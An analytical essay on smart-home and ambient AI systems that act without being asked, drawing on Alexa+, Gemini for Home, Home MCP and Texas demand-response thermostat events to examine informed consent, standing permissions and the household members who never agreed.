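# Smart-Home and Ambient AI That Acts Without the User's Knowledge: Consent, Visibility and Reversibility

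## What a home system does without being asked

A smart home is a dwelling in which software controls some of the equipment (heating, lights, locks, cameras, kitchen appliances) over a network. Early products mostly waited for a tap in an app or a spoken command. Current ones also act without being asked: a thermostat lowers the heating in a house that seems empty, a shopping service reorders supplies, a manufacturer installs new software overnight. Designers call the technology "ambient" when it works in the background from sensor readings, with no screen that anyone has to look at. An *unrequested action* is one that a home system takes without being asked at the time, whether or not someone permitted it earlier. Any such permission usually came from the *account holder*, the person who set up the system and accepted its terms. The *other occupants*, such as partners, children, lodgers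 and guests, are affected by these actions but did neither.

In this invented example, Maria set up the system in the house she shares with her partner Tom and, since December, Tom's mother Ruth. At ten past seven on an ordinary weekday evening in January, the thermostat lowers its target from 20 to 17 degrees because nobody has passed the hallway sensor for two hours. Ruth, who is reading in the back bedroom, gets cold after a while. Maria could see the change on her phone, but she is at work and has no reason to look. At eight, an assistant that Maria once told to keep her Thursdays free moves her dental appointment to the following week, and the dentist's office has the new time before she does. At half past nine, a shopping service orders detergent because the household usually runs out about now. It emails Maria but doesn't notify Tom, who bought a bottle that afternoon. Towards midnight,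 the kitchen speaker installs an update without anyone in the house knowing.

### From sensor to record

The heating change went through five steps. In the *sensing* step, a motion detector registered no movement in the hallway, and Maria's and Tom's phones may also have indicated that both were out. In the *inference* step, software used those readings to classify the house as empty. In the *decision* step, it selected the response set for an empty house, a target of 17 degrees. *Execution* was the signal to the boiler. The *record*, if the manufacturer provides one, lists the time, the old target and the new one.

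The only mistake here was the software's inference that the house was empty. The detector worked, and 17 degrees is a sensible target for an empty house, but two hours without activity in the hallway are just as consistent with Ruth reading at home. The record may not help her much either, because "Target changed to 17" is true but omits what she would want to know, that the thermostat's software had counted her as absent.

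Sensing and execution have to happen in the house, because the rooms and the boiler are there. Inference, decision and record can happen either on a device in the home (the *edge*) or on a company's servers (the *cloud*). A thermostat's own chip can handle a simple guess about occupancy, but large language models generally don't fit on one. Amazon runs the models behind Alexa+, its current assistant, on its cloud service Bedrock (Amazon, 2025). Edge processing can keep working when the internet connection fails, and it keeps more of the raw data in the home. Cloud processing allows bigger models, which the company can change without touching the device.

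Until March 2025, three Echo models could process the audio of a request on the device instead of sending it to Amazon's cloud (The Washington Times, 2025). According to SecurityWeek, these were the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15, and the option worked only for customers in the United States with the device set to English. On March 14 Amazon announced by email that the option would end on March 28. It said it was adding generative AI features that rely on its cloud, as quoted in BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon*. The email went to users who had the option switched on, according to Jackson's *Do You Hear What I Hear?* (2025). If they did nothing, Amazon changed their setting to "Don't save recordings", which sends the audio to the cloud and deletes it once Alexa has processed the request.

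Amazon also said that less than 0.03% of customers used the option. That figure is weak evidence that people did not care where their speech went, because customers who had a different model, lived in another country or used another language could not have chosen it.

A guest who talked to one of these speakers on March 27 and again on March 29 would have had little reason to suspect that her voice now left the house. She had not received the email, but the older arrangement had not informed her of anything either. Where the processing happens determines who else can get the data, but whether anyone learns of an action depends on what notices and records the maker builds and who receives them. A thermostat that does everything locally can lower the heating without a light, a sound or a log entry, and a cloud service can keep a minute-by-minute log in Maria's account, where Ruth cannot open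 it. Deleting the audio protects the privacy of the person who spoke, but it also means that nobody can later play back what the microphone picked up on the day the assistant did something odd.

### Five origins of an action

The same drop of three degrees could have come about in five ways, and from the back bedroom they would all have felt alike.

Tom might have said "make it a bit cooler" on his way out. The drop in temperature would then count as requested, although Ruth had no part in it. Speech recognition errors can make requests harder to distinguish from unrequested actions. Google's (2026) release notes for its Google Home products list a fix for alarms that confused AM with PM and an improvement in ignoring background speech. If a smart speaker acts on a remark that one person made to another, it treats the remark as a command even though nobody asked it to do anything.

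Or Maria might have written a rule that sets the temperature to 17 degrees at seven on weekdays. Such a rule is a *standing permission*, an agreement given once, in advance, to a class of later actions. Anyone who reads a rule tied to a clock can work out when it will take effect. In May 2026 Google began to let users start automations from a described scene instead, such as "Raccoon near trash bin" or "Car door left open". A model then judges whether the camera picture fits the description, so the rule, though in the user's own words, depends on an inference the user did not write. Google advises people to describe only what the camera can clearly see.

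The third origin is a pattern that software has derived from past behaviour. Suppose the household has turned the heating down around seven on most weekdays for a year, and the thermostat begins to do it unprompted, although nobody wrote a rule. The justification is *presumed consent*, which means treating people as agreeing because their habits suggest they would. Amazon's Hunches feature, which acts on observed habits, relies on presumed consent when nobody has agreed beforehand. This justification is weak for Ruth, because she did not live there during the year the pattern is based on.

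An outside company can also send the instruction. In *demand response*, a utility or its contractor adjusts customers' appliances to reduce load on the grid. For heating, the process usually starts when the utility forecasts a peak, such as on a freezing evening when many electric heat pumps will run at once. The utility or its contractor then signals the thermostat maker's servers, which send a lower target temperature to the thermostats in the programme. The old target returns after an hour or a few hours. Some programmes warm the house a little beforehand. The account holder has typically enrolled in exchange for a payment or a lower bill. Energy regulators also use the term for customers who cut their own consumption when prices rise, but those customers know about the change because they make it themselves.

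Unlike a learned pattern, demand response acts for a reason that lies outside the home. Ruth could inspect every sensor in the house and not find out why she was cold. Manufacturers' software updates also originate outside the home, as did Amazon's automatic switch of customers to Alexa+.

Finally, the drop could be one step in a plan. A *language-model agent* is software in which a large language model chooses a series of steps towards a goal and carries them out through other programs. Maria might have asked for a heating bill below a certain sum this month, and the agent might have chosen 17 degrees in the evenings to meet that goal, though she never mentioned the step. In a passage that 9to5Google reprints, Google describes Gemini for Home, its household assistant, as "non-deterministic" and explains that this means the software doesn't just follow a script. Maria can read a written rule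 to see what will happen, but she can at best guess how an agent will pursue a goal, and a guess that is right one day may be wrong the next.

One origin can also turn into another. Amazon lets Alexa+ customers create Routines (saved sequences of actions) entirely by voice. A spoken command then becomes a rule that applies every day, and months later the person who gave it may have forgotten it.

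### What current products can do

Amazon announced Alexa+ in February 2025, and by July 2026 it was available to all customers in the United States and Canada, with early access in eight other countries. It costs $19.99 a month and is free with a Prime membership. Alexa+ can control lights and robot vacuums, book restaurant tables, and order groceries from Amazon Fresh and Whole Foods, using what Amazon calls "experts", each a bundle of software and instructions for one type of task. A parent can forward the school's emails and ask Alexa+ to add all early dismissals to the calendar. For shopping, Amazon advertises that Alexa+ can automate "deal-finding, cart-building, and routine purchases" based on what it has learned about the customer. Its Auto Buy feature also completes the purchase, so the example of the detergent in Maria's house is realistic.

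Amazon's most telling example is a broken oven. Alexa+ is to find a repairer through the service marketplace Thumbtack, sign in, arrange the visit and report back when all is settled, with "no need to supervise or intervene". Amazon tells customers in the same announcement that all they have to do is ask. Both statements can be true, because the asking covers the outcome only. Which repairer comes, at what hour and at what price are choices that the customer never put into words. (Amazon writes about this capability in the future tense, even in the version of July 2026, and a maker's announcement is in any case poor evidence of how often a feature works.)

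Google's *Gemini for Home* introduces the assistant as the replacement for Google Assistant on the company's speakers and displays. In June 2026 it was still in early access. Most features in the release notes begin with a request. A user can say "Move my workout back an hour", or ask Gemini in one sentence to lower the blinds, dim the lights, set a timer and start a podcast. Google does not claim there that Gemini moves appointments unprompted, and the dental appointment in Maria's evening would take an agent with a goal and access to her calendar. The scene-triggered automations and the thermostats come closer to unrequested action. Nest thermostats can use the outdoor temperature to decide how to heat or cool the home, and since May an occupant with the controls at hand can pause this with one tap. Google warns that it produces the release notes with Gemini's help and that they may need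 correction, so they are better evidence of what Google meant to ship than of how the features behave.

According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, the assistant becomes available to everyone in the home as soon as one person switches to it, and compatible devices the household adds later always use Gemini.

Google opened its home system to other companies' agents on September 16, 2026 (Li, 2026, *Google Home MCP lets Antigravity, Claude control your smart home*). MCP, or Model Context Protocol, is an open standard from the AI company Anthropic that gives AI models a uniform way to reach outside data and tools. With Home MCP, Google says, agents such as Claude or OpenClaw can interact with all the devices and the event history in a Google home. Early testers had agents count the week's loads of laundry from device records. They also asked what the children did after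 school and got a summary across all the cameras, with clips. For now, the service is open only to US subscribers to a plan that costs $20 a month, according to Digital Trends' *Your Google Home can now take orders from Claude*, and they have to configure a Google Cloud project before the agent asks them to sign in and grant permissions.

Google confirms in its announcement that Home MCP prohibits "sensitive actions like unlocking doors" and limits how fast an agent can send requests. Tom's Guide's *Google just made a huge smart home move* adds opening garage doors and disarming alarms to the list of blocked actions, which Google's announcement does not mention. Because the prohibition applies at the execution step, the lock stays shut whatever the agent has inferred or planned, which makes it a sturdier protection than an instruction to the agent to be careful. But it covers little of what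 a home system does on an ordinary evening, since neither list includes heating, lighting or watching the children through the cameras. Google adds that, depending on the agent, the connection can lead to "unexpected or even undesired behavior" and advises users to read the policies and terms.

According to the newsletter AI Central, the only source for this claim, agents also cannot yet create automations through the server. If this is correct, an outside agent can act on the home only while it is connected, and it leaves no rules behind in Google Home when the user disconnects it.

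Google fixes some prohibitions for everybody, but Home Assistant, an open-source system that people run on their own hardware, leaves the limits to the user. It also accepts outside agents through MCP. According to Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol*, the agent may use whichever sets of tools the user allows, and by default that is all of them. One set limits the agent to devices that the user has chosen to expose. Another lets it read all logs and history "and perform any action". The person who runs the system can set stricter limits than Google does, but may never set any.

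### Four moments of knowledge

A person can learn about an action at setup, just before it happens, while it is happening or afterwards. At each later point, she has fewer or different ways to respond.

At setup, a person learns of a class of actions and can refuse the whole class. Maria read that the thermostat saves energy when everyone is out, but no setup screen could have told her that on a particular Wednesday in January it would fail to detect that Ruth was home. Both Gemini for Home and Home MCP ask for agreement at setup, when only the person holding the phone can respond. A notice just before an action, such as "lowering to 17 degrees in ten minutes", gives the person a last chance to prevent that one action. To *override* an action is to countermand the system while the action is in force. Afterwards, the person can only try to undo the effects, and only if they find out in time.

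For Maria's household the moments fall out as follows.

| Action | At setup | Just before | During | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating lowered | Maria, as a general feature | Nobody | Ruth, from the cold | Maria, if she opens the app |
| Appointment moved | Maria, as a goal | Nobody | Nobody | The dentist's office at once; Maria when she next checks her calendar |
| Detergent ordered | Maria, as a service | Nobody | Nobody | Maria, by email |
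| Update installed | Maria, somewhere in the terms | Nobody | Nobody | The manufacturer |

The "during" column calls for some caution because how long an action lasts depends on its kind. A lowered thermostat stays lowered for hours, and anyone who can reach it may turn it up. Placing an order takes a second, so purchases and bookings have practically no "during". If the maker gives no notice beforehand, only the time afterward remains.

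The makers' own examples also tend to have the system report after it acts. In the oven case, Alexa+ reports once it has arranged the repair. An agent on Home MCP can play a spoken message over a Google speaker when it finishes a task, which at least reaches anyone in the room, not just the person who receives the emails. Google's Home Brief gives a spoken recap of key events in the home while a person was away, but it requires the most expensive subscription, and it might say who came to the door without mentioning what the system did to the heating.

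## Informed consent and standing permission

When a customer complains about an action they didn't request, the company usually replies that the customer agreed to it, because the account holder accepted terms during setup that covered the action. Whether this is a good defence depends on what informed consent requires, which doctors, lawyers and philosophers had debated for decades before smart thermostats existed.

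### What makes consent informed

*The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter in a 1986 book by the bioethicists Faden and Beauchamp, begins with five elements of informed consent on which most writers agreed. *Disclosure* means that whoever proposes an action tells the person about it. *Understanding* means that the person takes this in. *Voluntariness* means that other people do not control the decision. *Competence* is the ability to make this particular decision, so someone may be competent to make a simple choice but not a complicated one. The fifth element is the act of consenting.

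They then argue that the list makes a poor definition, because it reflects the concerns of malpractice law and gives disclosure too much weight. A physician who needs an operation may understand it perfectly well without anyone explaining it to her. On their own definition, a person gives informed consent when she intentionally authorises someone to do a particular thing, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. Authorising is more than going along with something. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal has not given permission for it. Someone who authorises an action uses her own right to give another person the right to act, and takes on some of the responsibility for what follows. (The more recent list in Bioethics Today's *The Idea of a “Standard View” of Informed Consent* has seven elements, with authorisation as a separate last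 step after the decision.)

People can authorise broadly or narrowly. A patient could authorise her doctor to make every decision about her treatment, and Faden and Beauchamp would count that as informed consent. Informed consent can therefore include a standing permission, provided the person knows she has given it and has a fair idea of what it covers.

Hospitals and courts also use "informed consent" in a second sense, in which consent is valid if it follows the institution's rules, whatever the person understood or intended. Under a North Carolina statute that Faden and Beauchamp cite, a signed form was valid as long as a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the actual patient had not. The reverse can also happen. In another of their examples, a nineteen-year-old decides after long thought and good advice to give her twin a kidney, in a state where people under 21 cannot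 legally consent to surgery. She has authorised the operation, but her consent has no legal effect. With home systems, valid consent without understanding is the more likely problem, because a person can satisfy the rules by tapping "I agree" without understanding what they have agreed to.

Faden and Beauchamp confine their analysis of informed consent to medicine and research. They concede that one could stretch the term to cover hundreds of everyday authorisations, including appliance repairs and hiring an agent, but they deny that it has meant this in any significant document on the subject. Applying it to a thermostat therefore extends the term beyond their usage. The extension seems fair, although the timing and number of actions differ greatly. A surgeon usually acts once, fairly soon after the patient agrees, while a home system may act on the same agreement hundreds of times over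 several years.

European data protection law is closer to the home, but it regulates the processing of personal data rather than what devices do. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, so silence does not count, and people must be able to withdraw it at any time, as easily as they gave it. These conditions apply only where a company relies on consent and not on another legal ground, such as the need to carry out a contract. In Maria's house, they could apply to the readings that led the software to count everyone as out, but not to the drop from 20 to 17 degrees. A manufacturer could therefore handle the sensor data in full compliance with the GDPR without anyone having agreed to a colder bedroom.

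### The Texas test of June 16, 2021

In mid-June 2021, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates most of the state's grid, asked Texans to save electricity and set their thermostats to 78°F. On June 16, Brandon English came home from work to a hot house in Deer Park, near Houston. His wife and daughters, one of them three months old, had napped earlier that day and woken up sweating. By then it was 78°F indoors, according to KSDK's *'Woke up sweating'*. His wife turned the thermostat down at half past two. An alert then appeared on her phone, and the family worked out that someone had raised the temperature remotely for a three-hour "energy saving event".

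In Galveston, Karen Rogers's daughter noticed the thermostat going up. Rogers wondered whether an energy company could control it, searched, and found an activity log entry for a saving event that the utility had initiated. She described this in KPRC 2's *Local residents say smart thermostats were controlled remotely*.

CenterPoint Energy, which runs the power lines in the Houston area, told the station that it ran one of its two yearly tests that Wednesday from 2 to 5 p.m. Texas law prevents CenterPoint from offering such programmes directly to households, so it works through companies that sign them up. It notified these companies, and one of them, EnergyHub, adjusted the thermostats in its programme, Smart Savers Texas. Neither station explicitly links the English family's event to this test, but the day, area and length match. If it was the test, the family's event was a drill, although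 the grid was under strain that week.

EnergyHub could raise a thermostat's target by up to four degrees. In return, participants earned entries in a sweepstakes with a prize of $5,000. EnergyHub's sweepstakes rules for owners of Lux thermostats, one of the brands in the programme, gave one entry for each event, tests included, but none to anyone who opted out before the end. If the same rule applied to the English family's thermostat, turning it down at half past two cost them their entry. (The rules also offered an entry for each handwritten card that a person posted, up to a maximum of eight, with no hot afternoon attached.)

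Erika Diamond, EnergyHub's vice president of customer solutions, told KPRC 2 that people typically receive the offer in an app or by email. "Every participant actively agrees to the terms of the program", she said, and can opt out of an event at any time. She described the procedure in more detail in *Tucker Carlson distorts Texas' smart thermostat energy conservation programs* (Mulder, 2021), a PolitiFact fact-check. She said the app asks whether the customer wants to join and presents the terms. The customer completes the agreement digitally, then receives one email confirming the application and another accepting or rejecting it.

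Mulder checked a television host's claim that Texas power companies had raised people's thermostats "without their permission". He rated it False because the customers had given permission, even if some were not fully aware of the terms. He could not find out why the English family didn't know. Their thermostat had come with a home security package a few years earlier, and EnergyHub partners with several security dealers.

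English left the programme as soon as he found out about it. Rogers left too, and doubted that the event had saved anything, because her house then used more power to cool down again. Both families could override the change, unlike the customers in Colorado whose utility locked their thermostats during a heat wave the following year.

### Does accepting the terms cover each adjustment?

Spelled out, the company's defence has three premises:

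1. The customer accepted the terms.
2. The terms covered the adjustment on June 16.
3. Accepting terms is informed consent to each later instance of what they cover.

It follows that the customer gave informed consent to the adjustment on June 16. Diamond mentioned only agreeing to terms, which was enough to answer the television host. The defence needs the third premise to answer the English family, who complained that they hadn't known.

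The first premise rests on EnergyHub's description of its own sign-up process. It is plausible for most customers, though no report establishes who in the English household accepted the offer, or when. The second premise holds, at least under EnergyHub's 2021 *Program Terms and Conditions* for Lux thermostats, which allowed adjustments on weekdays from 1 to 7 p.m. during the season, at other times in system emergencies, and at any time for testing. EnergyHub estimated up to eight events but set no limit. For some services, it could adjust a thermostat that the customer had put on hold. Such broad terms cover almost any adjustment but give the customer little idea of what to expect.

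Some philosophers would largely accept the third premise. *Advance research directives* describes their view that consent is a declaration, an utterance that by itself changes what others may do, and that its validity does not depend on how much the speaker understood. This view is attractive when people agree in advance to research that nobody can yet tell them much about. It also fits ordinary contracts, since people are often bound by terms they have only skimmed. But even a valid declaration has a limited scope. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* describes consent as waiving a person's protection for a specific action, "in a precisely delineated manner". Permission for unlimited adjustments and tests at any hour is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

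A permission does little harm just by being old. Nobody would expect the heating rule Maria wrote in January to lapse by June. But in EnergyHub's programme, the permission could broaden over time. Under the 2021 terms, the company could re-enrol participants for later seasons at its own discretion, on the terms then in force. It could also change the terms at any time. It would email participants about material changes, and anyone who then stayed in the programme counted as having accepted them.

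A comparison with EnergyHub's 2026 *Program Terms and Conditions* for the Power Savers Texas programme gives an idea of how much can change in five years.

| | Smart Savers Texas, 2021 (Lux version) | Power Savers Texas, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Season | May 1 to September 30 | All year, split into winter and summer |
| Days | Monday to Friday | Every day |
| Usual hours | 1 to 7 p.m. | Winter: 6 to 10 a.m. and 6 to 10 p.m. Summer: 4 to 9 p.m. |
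| Expected events | Up to 8, no limit | Up to 8 a season, no limit |
| Testing | At any time | At any time |

The usual hours have increased from 30 a week for five months to 35 a week in summer and 56 in winter. Much of the wording in the two documents is identical, which suggests that the newer programme grew out of the older one, though EnergyHub does not state this in either. If the company carried participants over, people who agreed to warmer weekday afternoons in summer have now also agreed to colder mornings in January.

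Customers may also forget that they gave permission, which is a different problem. FOX 4's *Some smart thermostats adjusted remotely during ERCOT's call for conservation* told viewers in Dallas that "while you might not remember, you gave permission". That may well be right, because a forgotten permission can still be binding, just as a forgotten subscription still has to be paid for. But EnergyHub's defence also relies on the right to opt out, and people who have forgotten the programme can't use that right until they notice the heat and trace its cause. The English family had the right to opt out throughout their nap, but couldn't use it while they were asleep. In the 2021 terms, customers authorise EnergyHub to notify them about adjustments, but EnergyHub does not promise to do so beforehand. Advance notice is feasible on a large scale. Mulder reports that CPS Energy in San Antonio, with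 about 150,000 customers in its programme, announces events on their phones and thermostats, on social media and in the local news.

When enrolment is bundled with a product, the customer may never have known about it. Rick O'Loughlin, who lives near Houston, kept his thermostat at 80 degrees to save energy. One day in May he found it at 84 and his dogs panting, he says in KPRC 2's *You may be giving others access to change your home thermostat*. He turned it down, and it went up again the same day. His electricity company, TriEagle Energy, said he had agreed to this when he installed the free smart thermostat it had sent him, because customers who buy one of its plans with a thermostat "also agree to participate in our demand response program". Another supplier, Energy Texas, offers a plan that includes a thermostat and enrols customers automatically once they have the device.

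O'Loughlin admitted that he should have read the fine print. Nobody forced him to take the thermostat, so the weak point in his consent is his understanding of what he agreed to. But careful reading probably would not have told him enough. When he called, TriEagle could not tell him how it decides to adjust thermostats or by how many degrees. It later told the station that it adjusts them by "a few degrees for a short time", normally less than an hour, and stressed that customers can always override an event without penalty. It also said that it had adjusted its customers' thermostats "often" that year, at a time when ERCOT had declared no emergency.

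Circumstances inside the home also change. If the English family gave permission when the thermostat was installed, they gave it before the baby was born. Two healthy adults might reasonably accept a house at 78 degrees in return for a lottery ticket and then decide differently once they have a newborn, but nothing in the terms prompted anyone to ask the family again. Nothing prompted a new request for permission when Ruth moved into Maria's house, either.

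The third premise therefore fails as a general rule, because accepting terms amounts to informed consent to a later adjustment only if the customer understood roughly what could happen, still knows about the permission, and lives in circumstances similar to those in which she gave it. EnergyHub probably had effective consent from its participants, so Mulder's verdict stands. Nobody has shown that EnergyHub had the English family's informed consent.

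It is unclear how common such surprises are. Texas's Public Utility Commission counted 74,694 residential customers in the smart-thermostat programmes of three utilities in 2021, but it keeps no count for retail suppliers such as TriEagle. The news reports describe a handful of people who were surprised, but households that remembered signing up had little reason to call a television station. The surprise also recurred. In July 2022, The Star's *Is your electric company remotely adjusting your thermostat?* (2022) covered another round of remote adjustments in Texas, and a spokesperson for the supplier TXU again stressed that tens of thousands of customers "elect to participate".

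### Whether a habit can give permission

EnergyHub could at least point to terms that someone had accepted, but software that acts on learned habits often has much less evidence of consent. When Amazon introduced Alexa Hunches in the United States in 2018, the feature only made suggestions. If a customer said "Goodnight" while a light was still on, Alexa offered to turn it off, and the customer had to reply or tap a notification before Alexa did so, according to TechRadar's *Alexa can now control your smart home gadgets without voice commands*.

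In *Coming Soon*, Grossman (2020) told device makers on Amazon's behalf in September 2020 that Alexa would soon be able to act on a hunch without being asked. *Alexa Can Now Adjust Your Smart Home Devices Without Needing to Ask* (2021) reports that customers got the option in January 2021, about a month after manufacturers did. Suggestions remained the default. Pocket-lint explains that customers had to turn on automatic actions in the app and select the hunches that Alexa could act on.

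Alexa's hunches software finds patterns in when people talk to Alexa and use their devices. It relies on device makers to tell Amazon whenever a device changes state. GearBrain's *Automated hunches system for Alexa* gives the example of a customer who turns off the same light at about the same time every evening. After a while, Alexa can turn it off for them, and it can also learn that another light usually stays on all night.

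Amazon asked for and received a standing permission from the account holder, for instance to turn off lights when people are asleep. The rest relies on presumed consent, because the software infers from habits which light to turn off, when to do it and whether everyone is in bed. For people other than the account holder, those habits are the only form of agreement.

Suppose Tom has turned off the landing light at eleven every night for a year. His habit is good evidence that he wants the light off at eleven. But on Faden and Beauchamp's account, he would authorise someone else to act only if he intended to give them the right to do so, and he had no such intention when he turned off the light. The GDPR similarly requires a clear affirmative act for consent to the processing of personal data.

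Better predictions would not give the software Tom's permission. If it were right on 95% of nights, it would still be wrong about 18 times a year, probably on unusual nights, such as when Ruth is ill or a guest is looking for the bathroom. Even perfect accuracy would only establish what Tom wants. A neighbour who takes Tom's ladder without asking, knowing for certain that Tom would lend it, may have done nothing terrible, but he doesn't have Tom's permission.

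The better defence of automatic lights is that little is at stake. Faden and Beauchamp accept that doctors may make many routine, low-risk decisions without seeking consent for each one, and a light that anyone can switch back on seems comparable. This argument justifies acting without consent only when the stakes are low, so it doesn't cover the heating in Ruth's room or an order for detergent, however regular the household's habits are.

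For thermostats, Amazon and its partners added a sensible rule that a customer's express requests take priority over the software's predictions. *Now Available* (Grossman, 2020) describes how Resideo, which makes Honeywell Home thermostats, turns off the schedule in its own app when a customer lets Hunches take over, and shows there that Hunches is in control. If the customer later enables a schedule, Hunches stops controlling the thermostat.

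Looking ahead to 2021, Amazon also wrote that Alexa could now "infer latent goals", meaning what a customer may be trying to accomplish, and suggest a suitable feature. Alexa needs no permission to infer a goal if it only makes a suggestion, which the customer can ignore. If it acts on the inference, someone must have authorised the action, unless the action is as trivial as the landing light.

### The cost of asking again

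If old permissions and habits are both unreliable, home systems could ask for consent more often. The strongest objection is that people would stop reading the questions. The legal scholar Daniel Solove argued in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that even a well-informed and rational person cannot manage consent separately with every organisation that handles her data, because there are too many of them. Ewa Luger and Tom Rodden have argued that ubiquitous computing, an older name for ambient technology, fits poorly with a model of consent based on a single agreement.

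Maria's household had four unrequested actions in one evening. At that rate, asking her before each one would mean about 1,460 questions a year, and well before the year ended she would be tapping "yes" just to clear the screen. That would be worse than not asking, because the company could produce a record of her agreement to every action although she had considered almost none of them.

The objection is much weaker for rare events. EnergyHub's *Power Savers Texas FAQ* estimates two to eight adjustments per season, and hardly anyone would tire of eight questions in six months. But the grid needs the reduction within the hour, and people who are asleep or at work may not answer in time.

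An emergency in Michigan provides some evidence on how households respond. On January 30, 2019, in extreme cold, a fire broke out at the largest gas storage site of the utility Consumers Energy. From about 2:30 p.m., the utility asked households by email, on social media and through the press to turn down their heating. At 10:30 p.m., the state sent a mobile phone alert asking everyone to lower their heating to 65°F or less.

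Brewer and Crozier (2025), in *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?*, used smart-thermostat data to compare 3,036 households in Michigan with 9,221 in four neighbouring states that had similar weather but no such request. To separate the effect of the request from that of the cold, they subtracted the change in the other states from the change in Michigan over the same period. In the eight hours before the phone alert, the appeals led only an additional 0.4% of households to set their thermostats to 65 degrees or below. After the alert, the figure averaged 14.2% and peaked at over 20%, and the response began within five minutes. Over the whole emergency, households lowered their thermostats by 1.1 degrees on average, and their furnaces ran about 6% less.

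The same request got very different results depending on how it arrived. Brewer and Crozier think the alert made people take the emergency seriously, though they can't rule out that the earlier messages reached fewer people. The alert also went to phones regardless of whose name was on the thermostat account, so someone in Ruth's position would have received it.

The results are less encouraging for a grid operator. About 27% of the Michigan households normally kept their heating at 65 degrees or below, and most of the others did not come down that far even at the peak of the response. A programme that changes the target temperature by up to four degrees unless the customer intervenes probably reduces each home's energy use more. The comparison is loose, since the Michigan request went to the general public in winter and the Texas programme covered people who had enrolled for summer. Michigan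 households also had to change the setting themselves, and more of them might have agreed if they had only needed to tap "yes".

The study also can't show whether repeated requests cause fatigue, because it covers one alert in one emergency. Compliance was falling before the emergency ended, and Brewer and Crozier conclude that keeping it high would probably take repeated requests. The households had volunteered their thermostat data for research, so they may be unusually cooperative, although a comparison with the utility's gas figures gave no sign that this had inflated the results.

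A home system can ask for consent more than once without asking before every action. One way is for the user to permit a limited set of actions in advance and have the system ask about the rest. Maria could allow adjustments of up to two degrees on weekday afternoons, except when a sensor registers someone in the back bedroom, and have the system ask her about anything else. Amazon offers a modest version of this by listing its hunches separately, so a customer can let the system control the lights but not the thermostat.

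Permissions can also expire. EnergyHub's programme already has seasons, so the company could easily let each permission end with the season and ask for a new one in an email that lists how often it adjusted the thermostat and by how much. That adds one or two questions a year. Some people will miss the email and drop out, including some who would happily have stayed and some who never knew they were enrolled.

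Faden and Beauchamp judge one set of consent rules better than another, other things being equal, if it produces more informed consents, turns away fewer people who have given informed consent, and accepts fewer agreements that weren't really informed. Annual renewal clearly does well at screening out uninformed agreements, but it probably turns away more people who did give informed consent. Nobody in the Texas case has published figures showing which effect is larger. EnergyHub has a financial reason to prefer automatic re-enrolment, because its programmes earn it roughly $12 to $40 per kilowatt whether or not a household remembers being enrolled.

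Companies can ask users to renew their permission when a programme changes, rather than on a fixed schedule. When EnergyHub adds winter mornings to a summer programme, its current terms treat a user's silence as consent to both. It could instead keep the existing permission for summer and include winter only if the user agrees.

Withdrawal also needs to be easy. For a single event in Texas it largely is, because customers only have to turn the thermostat back. In Space City Weather's *Energy conservation, smart thermostats and a reminder from Reliant*, the supplier Reliant said it had reviewed similar programmes across the state and found none that penalised customers for opting out. That depends on what counts as a penalty. Losing a sweepstakes entry is minor, but EnergyHub also warns participants that leaving the programme may make them ineligible to rejoin. The legal cooling-off period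 of three business days also helps little, because EnergyHub estimates that processing an application takes six to ten weeks, so the period may well end before the customer has experienced a single adjustment.

Energy Texas' *Here's How to Connect Your Amazon or Honeywell Smart Thermostat* sets a stricter limit, under which customers who want the monthly credit may override no more than three events per billing cycle. After three overrides, a family with a newborn would have a financial reason not to override a fourth event, even on a hot afternoon.

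## People in the home who never agreed

Even if Maria had read every term and renewed her permission each winter, Ruth still wouldn't have agreed to anything. If consent waives a person's own protection against some action, Maria can waive hers but not Ruth's.

Not everyone in the house must approve every setting. The person who pays for the heating may choose a temperature that a visitor finds chilly, and parents make many decisions for an eight-year-old. But Maria's agreement shows only that the company did not wrong Maria. Whether the action was fair to Ruth depends on what it did to her, and on whether she could have found out about it, refused it or changed it.

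### The installer and the rest of the household

In *Who's In Control?*, Geeng and Roesner (2019) studied how people in different living situations share control of connected devices. The study had 18 participants, according to *A Survey of User Perspectives on Security and Privacy* (2022). Geeng and Roesner call the person who wanted the devices the "smart home driver". According to the summary of their findings in *On the Principle of Accountability* (2020), drivers were usually men, took more interest in learning how the devices worked, and controlled other people's access to them. The others relied on the driver whenever something had to change. Some roommates set the temperature through an app that others in the home did not use.

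*You, Me, and IoT* (2020) reports that tensions could arise when people chose or installed a device, during ordinary use, when something went wrong, or over the long term. A permission given at setup can only deal with disagreements that somebody foresaw then.

Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021), in *We Just Use What They Give Us*, call people who introduce new functions to the home "pilots" and those who don't "passengers". Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Just Automate It*, give the most detailed recent picture of life as a passenger. They visited 21 Taiwanese families and interviewed 23 parents and 23 children aged 7 to 12. Heather, one of the mothers (the names are pseudonyms), has to change the air-conditioning schedule on her husband's phone because he introduced most of the devices. Tyler, a father in another family, told the researchers that "the best way is no communication".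 He sometimes disabled a wall control so that his wife couldn't use the voice assistant to turn on the lights in the morning, and she thought the assistant was broken.

Automation also made work for people who hadn't asked for it. Brandon used his phone to schedule his daughter Emma's air conditioner. Emma falls asleep at a different time each night, so her mother, Ashley, waits until Emma is asleep and starts the automatic shut-off by hand. When Ashley forgets, Brandon messages her the next morning that the air conditioner is still running. Across the sample, fathers more often configured the technology, and mothers more often adjusted it when circumstances changed.

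A study of twenty-one families can't show how common this is, and some of the appliances the families called smart weren't connected to anything. But the pattern also appears outside Taiwan. *Control in Context* (Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues, 2026) examines how smart-home users move between different ways of controlling their devices. Its slides quote a participant who says that if he adds a routine in the app for Tapo devices, his wife "can't change it".

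### What each person can know, refuse and change

The other occupants differ a good deal among themselves, most of all in what it costs them to say no.

| | Can usually know | Can refuse by | Can usually change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | What the account holder mentions or shares in the app | Objecting to the purchase, if anyone asks | Shared functions and wall controls |
| Child | What they see and hear | Protesting | Whatever responds to their voice or hand |
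| Guest | Often not even that the devices exist | Going home | Wall controls, if the host doesn't mind |
| Carer or domestic worker | What the employer discloses | Giving up the job | What the employer permits |
| Tenant | What the landlord discloses | Giving up the home | Perhaps nothing, if the landlord holds the account |

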